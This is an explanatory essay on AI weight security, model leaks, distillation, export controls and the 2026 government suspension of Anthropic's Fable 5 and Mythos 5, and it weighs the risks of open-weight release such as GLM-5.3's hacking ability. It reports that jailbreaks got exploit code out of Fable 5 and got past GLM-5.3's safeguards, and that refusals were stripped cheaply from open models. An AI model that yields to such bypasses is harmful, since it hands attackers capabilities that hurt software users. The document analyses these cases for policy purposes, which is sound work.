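Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy linked weight security to a model's abilities. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) paired a deployment standard for safeguards against misuse with a security standard for the weights. Anthropic activated both ASL-3 standards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

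The deployment half targeted only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it added little protection against ordinary cybercrime or fraud. The security half comprised more than 100 controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on data leaving the company's network. Anthropic designed it to stop criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies. Its scope excluded states that target Anthropic specifically, a few groups with state-level resources and, after a policy change shortly before activation, sophisticated insiders. Its aim was therefore close to SL3, but with weaker protection against employees.

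In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and drops its earlier commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fall behind. Anthropic argued that one company cannot achieve some protections alone, and cited RAND's SL5 as an example. This is a fair reading of RAND, but it also means that a model can become valuable enough for a state to make stealing it a top priority before the developer is able to prevent the theft.

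In August 2026, while still developing Astra, OpenAI tightened its security by announcing isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the weights. In September it rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first to reach that level, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Protection during development matters because a thief could take an unfinished model before anyone has trained it to refuse harmful requests.

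Outsiders can say little about which level developers have reached. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026), which extends the framework to the know-how behind AI models, suggests that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures required at the lower levels. But a speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, said that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which would not meet even SL2.

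### Leaks and distillation

In the best-known leaks of model weights, the developer had given the file to outsiders it trusted, so the leaks did not require any of the more exotic methods RAND describes. Meta released LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan. In January 2024, a compressed version of a Mistral model appeared on Hugging Face, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both leaks support Shevlane's preference for keeping the system on the developer's servers, because a developer can later cut off a vetted user of a hosted model but not one who has the file.

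There is less public evidence about theft by hackers. The ShinyHunters case involved stolen access to a hosted model, and the victim could end that access by cancelling the key. But a lack of known thefts does not show that the weights are safe. National security experts told RAND that the public never learns of the vast majority of attacks by highly resourced states, and that most such intruders remain undetected for years.

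An attacker can also copy some of a model's abilities without taking its weights, by training another model on its answers (distillation). In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which would not look unusual for a busy programmer, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across accounts to find them.

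Distillation, which trains a second model on the first one's answers, gives an imperfect copy and probably spreads some dangerous abilities more easily than others. If a classifier blocks answers about pathogens, those answers never reach the second model's training data. Hacking skill is harder to hold back, since harmless coding answers may still improve the second model's ability to attack software. Stronger weight security would not prevent distillation, and a developer can reduce it only by monitoring or restricting its customers.

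Technical knowledge can leak as well as model weights. RAND points out that some insights can be shared in a brief conversation, and that disclosing them could make dangerous capabilities easier to develop. A company could protect its weights perfectly and still lose part of its lead if an employee shares such insights with a rival.

### California's bill and the export rule

Governments have tried to turn some of these precautions into law. California's SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Before training began, the developer would have had to put protections in place against theft, misuse and unsafe modification of the model, and be able to shut it down completely.

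Open-source developers objected that nobody can shut down copies on other people's computers, and legislators amended the bill to limit the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. It was harder to meet the objection that developers would be responsible for other people's changes to their models. Someone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning could become responsible for the resulting model, but below that amount the original developer still had to take reasonable care that modified versions did not cause catastrophic harm. Researchers had removed Llama 2's refusals for less than $200, so a developer who published weights would have been responsible for changes that almost anyone could afford to make.

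Supporters could answer that a model able to cause a catastrophe after a $200 modification should not be public. Governor Gavin Newsom gave a different reason for vetoing the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out large, expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights.

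The federal government went further in January 2025, when the Commerce Department made the weights of the most powerful closed models subject to export controls. Companies would have needed a licence to send those weights to many countries. The rule exempted open-weight models, as well as closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. That exemption reflects marginal risk, because guarding a model's weights achieves little if anyone can download a better model. But it also let a company avoid the control by publishing its weights. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, calling it a burden on American innovation.

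### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that, under export controls, it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, wherever that person was. Breaking the order could bring civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter as relayed by Dong Jing (2026) on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. While the January 2025 rule had controlled the weight file, this order also covered people who used the models on Anthropic's own servers, including foreigners living in the United States.

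Anthropic had no reliable way to verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises other AI companies to consider whether they need real-time nationality checks. Ordinary vetting might not establish nationality. Anthropic's programme for defenders, for example, accepts driving licences, which usually do not show it.

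The letter contained no specific reason for the restrictions. Anthropic understood that the government was responding to the jailbreak that Amazon researchers had used to get exploit code from Fable 5. A source told Reuters that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns about the models that week, as reported in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026).

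Anthropic called the order disproportionate, arguing that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people and that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that an unnamed senior official instead blamed the order on the company's response to the government's concerns, which he said had damaged trust. Wallstreetcn reported that the White House had phoned Anthropic repeatedly before the order and that the company had refused to withdraw Fable 5.

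The technical evidence favours Anthropic. Its tests showed that much weaker models could produce the same exploit, and Anthropic says the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. But the official's complaint was about how the company behaved, which those tests cannot settle. The government also could not have been sure on June 12 how far the jailbreak went, since Anthropic and its partners spent the next two weeks reviewing it.

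On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of American defenders and infrastructure providers. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic added a classifier to block the reported technique. Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to quickly share information about serious jailbreaks.

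DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, in *Fable's Return and Fallout*, described the episode as the first time a government had forced a developer to suspend general access to a model. It criticised the lack of a predictable process and warned that other countries now had more reason to build their own models. (The newsletter disclosed that Andrew Ng, DeepLearning.AI's founder, is on Amazon's board.) Anthropic, too, asked for lasting rules that apply equally to all leading developers.

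The order took effect within hours because Anthropic held the only authorised copies of the weights and could switch off the service. After the order, people could still download and run Kimi K2.7, the open-weight model that had reproduced the same exploit in Anthropic's tests.

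## The case for and against releasing weights

The effect of letting anyone download a model such as Kimi K2.7 depends on what people could do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues found that many studies of misuse had skipped this comparison, and they set out a procedure for making it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). For example, a researcher who shows that a chatbot can explain how to grow a virus has learned little about the chatbot's effect if a search engine turns up the same instructions.

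### Measuring marginal risk

The procedure has six steps. One of the threats that Kapoor and colleagues put through it was the automated search for software flaws, and their answers from early 2024 ran roughly as follows:

| Step | Automated search for software flaws |
|---|---|
| Name the threat | Criminals use an open-weight model to find flaws and break into systems |
| Estimate the risk without open models | Attackers already have free tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until it crashes |
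| List the existing defences | Defenders use the same tools, pay outsiders who report flaws, and issue patches |
| Look for evidence of added risk | No evidence yet that open models help attackers more than the older tools do |
| Ask how easily people can defend against the added risk | Defenders can run the same models on their own code |
| State the assumptions | Defenders must keep patching in time |

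Judging open models by the risk they add beyond closed models and existing technology does not always favour release. "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (Kapoor et al., 2024) used this method and concluded that open models added little at the time to the threat of attackers using AI to find software vulnerabilities. It reached the opposite conclusion about sexual deepfakes of real people, because open image models had already made these much easier to produce and nobody had a good defence.

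The weak point of judging a release by the risk it adds is the baseline, meaning what attackers already have. If each of ten successive models makes an attack 10% more likely to succeed than the model before it, together they multiply the chance of success by about 2.6. A developer who compares a new model only with the latest rival's will see just the small step and miss the cumulative increase. Analysts can also disagree about whether the baseline should include closed models that are easy to jailbreak.

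The US government adopted the marginal-risk standard in a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

### OpenAI's change of course

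In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared that people would use it for spam and fake news. It released increasingly large versions over the next nine months, ending with the full model in November, when it said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It then kept its main language models closed for more than five years. In January 2025, as an open model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek drew users worldwide, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had been on the wrong side of history on open source.

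Before OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers modified the larger one as a well-equipped attacker might. They trained it to stop refusing, then trained it further on biology problems with a web browser and on hacking challenges with coding tools. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the modified model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" risk threshold in both subjects. It was at most slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. Modifying the model in this way is a much more realistic test than checking whether the published version refuses, but the result covers only the training methods OpenAI tried, and OpenAI was evaluating its own product.

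### What AI adds for a novice in a laboratory

The best evidence about marginal risk for biological weapons comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic code. Some could use AI models, and the rest had only the internet. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

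So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a moderate effect. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, and the researchers later estimated the benefit on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a range from a slight hindrance to more than double.

The trial also tested models from mid-2025, which open models have since overtaken. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, rated GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models in the comparison. Nobody has published a similar trial with a model as capable as GLM-5.2, so it is unknown whether the reassuring result for mid-2025 models holds for current ones.

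### The capability lag

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published its first measurement of this lag for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

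The institute used two kinds of test. The first consisted of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need more than ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

The second was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where an attacker must complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates this would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The network had no defenders. AISI treats this result as the weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

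Open models were also cheaper to run, at the developers' advertised prices:

| | Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run on a simulated network | about $85 | $46 | about $85 | $1.19 |
| One short task that both models in the pair always solve | $15.17 | $6.12 | $12.50 | $0.28 |

DeepSeek's V4-Pro got less far through the network than an older, smaller Claude model. Its run was cheap partly because of the model's price, not because of its skill. At 28 cents a task, an attacker can still afford many failures.

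A closed developer's safeguards keep an ability away from attackers only until an open model has it too, so defenders have to do all their work during that lag. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lag is five months. The developer takes a month to approve defenders, the defenders take a month to find the flaws, and the software's maintainers take a month to write the fixes. Users then have two months to install them, and many organisations take longer than that. If the lag were ten months, users would have seven months.

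The interval starts again with each new ability, so a closed developer is always protecting roughly the last few months of progress. The value of this protection depends on how fast the field is moving. AISI warned that it could not predict from its figures when open models would match the large jump in hacking skill that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Z.ai came close to matching it within five months.

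### GLM-5.3

Z.ai, a Beijing company listed in Hong Kong, announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights for two weeks. It had trained the model to find software flaws, and the model had also become much better than planned at exploiting them. Baptista and Chen of Reuters quoted Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, as saying he believed no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

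By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well models find software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, where a model has to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 78.0% for Mythos 5.

During the delay, Z.ai gave selected security partners access and worked on its safeguards, which included screening requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse. It planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. Of these protections, only the model's training to refuse could remain once the weights were released. Z.ai conceded that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The company also said that its models had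 found more than 2,400 flaws in other people's software, over 1,000 of them serious, and two weeks is very little time to fix that many.

The weights appeared on Hugging Face on August 28. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) put the minimum hardware requirement at 217 gigabytes, which is too much for an ordinary home computer, but a criminal group could rent a server that meets it.

On September 17 CAISI published an assessment that called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In Anthropic's assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published twelve days later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious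 hackers could do, though they accepted that defenders would benefit too.

Vonk's *Open weights, no brakes* (2026) reports Anthropic's scores. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56. On a harder set of 100 tasks, the two models succeeded in 4% and 6% respectively, where GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had scored zero. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's refusals at about $1,200.

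Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3 and has an obvious interest in showing that an open rival is dangerous, but others have found much the same ability. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). The comparison of safeguards deserves more caution. CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks, so the refusal rate depends heavily on how the tester words the request.

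Closed models had meanwhile improved. In July, American and British government testers found that the best of them, with safeguards off, could run code of their choosing in about 20 of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Kimi K3, then the strongest open model on these tasks, could do so in none, which the article took as a sign that the alarm might exceed the threat. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, equivalent to about five of the 41 tasks. The set-ups may have differed, but on these numbers open models went from zero to a quarter of the closed models' score in about a month.

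### Whether harm followed

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has worked on open models at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, took the absence of a disaster as evidence that predictions of unprecedented harm were wrong. More than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, he wrote that there was little sign of change, and that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had leaked in April. He expected more security incidents, but thought they would look like an acceleration of existing problems.

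A run of critical flaws then emerged in widely used software, including PHP and GitLab, and became known as "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his earlier view but said he was nervous about it. He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software, and he gave more credit to those in AI safety who had predicted instability without predicting catastrophe. He also pointed to an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could copy files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. A real attacker would still have to get victims to visit the page and then do something with the files.

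The flaws disclosed in October are poor evidence about open weights. Lambert links them to AI models in general, and closed models had been finding thousands of serious flaws since April. A jump in disclosures can also mean that defenders are finding and reporting flaws faster. The disclosures came about two months after GLM-5.3's release, but the timing alone doesn't show that the model found any of the flaws or that attackers used the model. Lambert also mentions a suspected theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but warns that thefts were common in the industry long before AI.

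The closest thing to an attributed case is an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Axios reported in August that researchers at the security firm Dream had found open-source AI agents in the attack. This was before anyone outside Z.ai's circle had GLM-5.3, and an open-source agent program may run on a closed model.

The lack of attributed attacks is also weak evidence that the release did little harm, because no developer sees what people do with GLM-5.3 on a rented server. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that criminal groups stand to gain this privacy, because they could direct teams of hacking agents through a whole break-in on their own machines. Public records of AI misuse will therefore overstate the share that involves closed models. The evidence supports a narrower claim than either camp makes, which is that GLM-5.3 gave anyone with a server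 an exploit-building ability that few people had in April. Nobody has yet shown publicly how much damage it has done.

### Other reasons to publish, and who gives them

Hugging Face, whose business is hosting open models, advises defenders to keep an open model ready because closed models refused to help it investigate an attack. Some safety research is also impossible without the weights, and AISI says its own transparency team depends on them. Mozilla, which has a business interest in open AI tools, organised a public statement in 2023 arguing that outside scrutiny makes AI safer.

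The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the chipmaker Nvidia argue that releasing weights helps competition, because a few large laboratories cannot set the price and terms for everyone if start-ups can build on free models. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in such start-ups, including Mistral, and Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models. Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, compare open models with open-source software, which they call safe, secure and good for growth. The comparison is stronger for cost and access than for safety, because a maintainer can read source code and correct a faulty line, but nobody can yet do that reliably with billions of weights.

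Companies on both sides of the debate stand to gain from their arguments. Three days after the GLM-5.3 announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with near-leading hacking abilities would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He may be right, but OpenAI would also sell more if such models did not exist. Z.ai benefits from the opposite argument, that small security teams should not have to depend on a few closed providers. Its market value rose from $7 billion to about $65 billion between its January listing and mid-July, on 2025 revenue of only $105 million, according to CAISI.

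Meta tried to combine open weights with protections outside the model. Alongside its Llama models it released a classifier, Llama Guard, and later LlamaFirewall, which monitors AI agents for hijacking and unsafe code. These tools help honest companies that build products on Llama, but a criminal can leave them out. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, who had been the best-known champion of open release, wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, and the company has since moved to a mix of closed and open models.

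The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, doubts that releasing weights increases competition. In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), Widder, Whittaker and West, two of whom have led the institute, point out that a start-up with free weights still needs computing power, data and skilled staff, and a few companies control most of these. Publishing weights can even strengthen the publisher if outsiders improve its product for free. On this view, free weights may lower the price of AI without changing who controls it, although a hospital or government that can run its own copy does gain some independence.

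### Current policy

Governments have mostly encouraged open weights while leaving themselves room to restrict them later. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open models, but by August 2026 the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate them, according to Axios. The EU's AI Act exempts developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence from some paperwork, such as technical documentation for regulators. They must still have a copyright policy and summarise their training data, and they lose the exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. China's government promotes open-source AI as industrial policy, but its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, lists the misuse of open models among the risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*,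 which does not recommend a policy, says open weights have large benefits for research and for people with few resources, but that their misuse is harder to trace.

### Society's own defences

If dangerous abilities reach the public a few months after the first closed model has them, defenders have to use those months to make attacks harder. A Lawfare security column argues that governments should prepare for everyone having a model as strong as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. It recommends that they put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing public and private systems.

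In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues for "d/acc", or defensive acceleration. He wants people to first build technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as software mathematically proven to be free of certain flaws, cleaner indoor air, and faster vaccines. Supporters of closed models have to account for the fact that their restrictions expire. Supporters of open models often say that defenders will benefit as much as attackers, but Buterin's proposal shows how much work that takes, since someone still has to patch a hospital's old computers after a model is released.

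In January 2025 Buterin suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency, in case defences are not ready in time. Such a drastic measure would probably be needed more in biology than in computing, because a software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day, while even a fast vaccine takes months to test and manufacture. A five-month lag is uncomfortable for software, but in biology it could be over before the first doses arrive.
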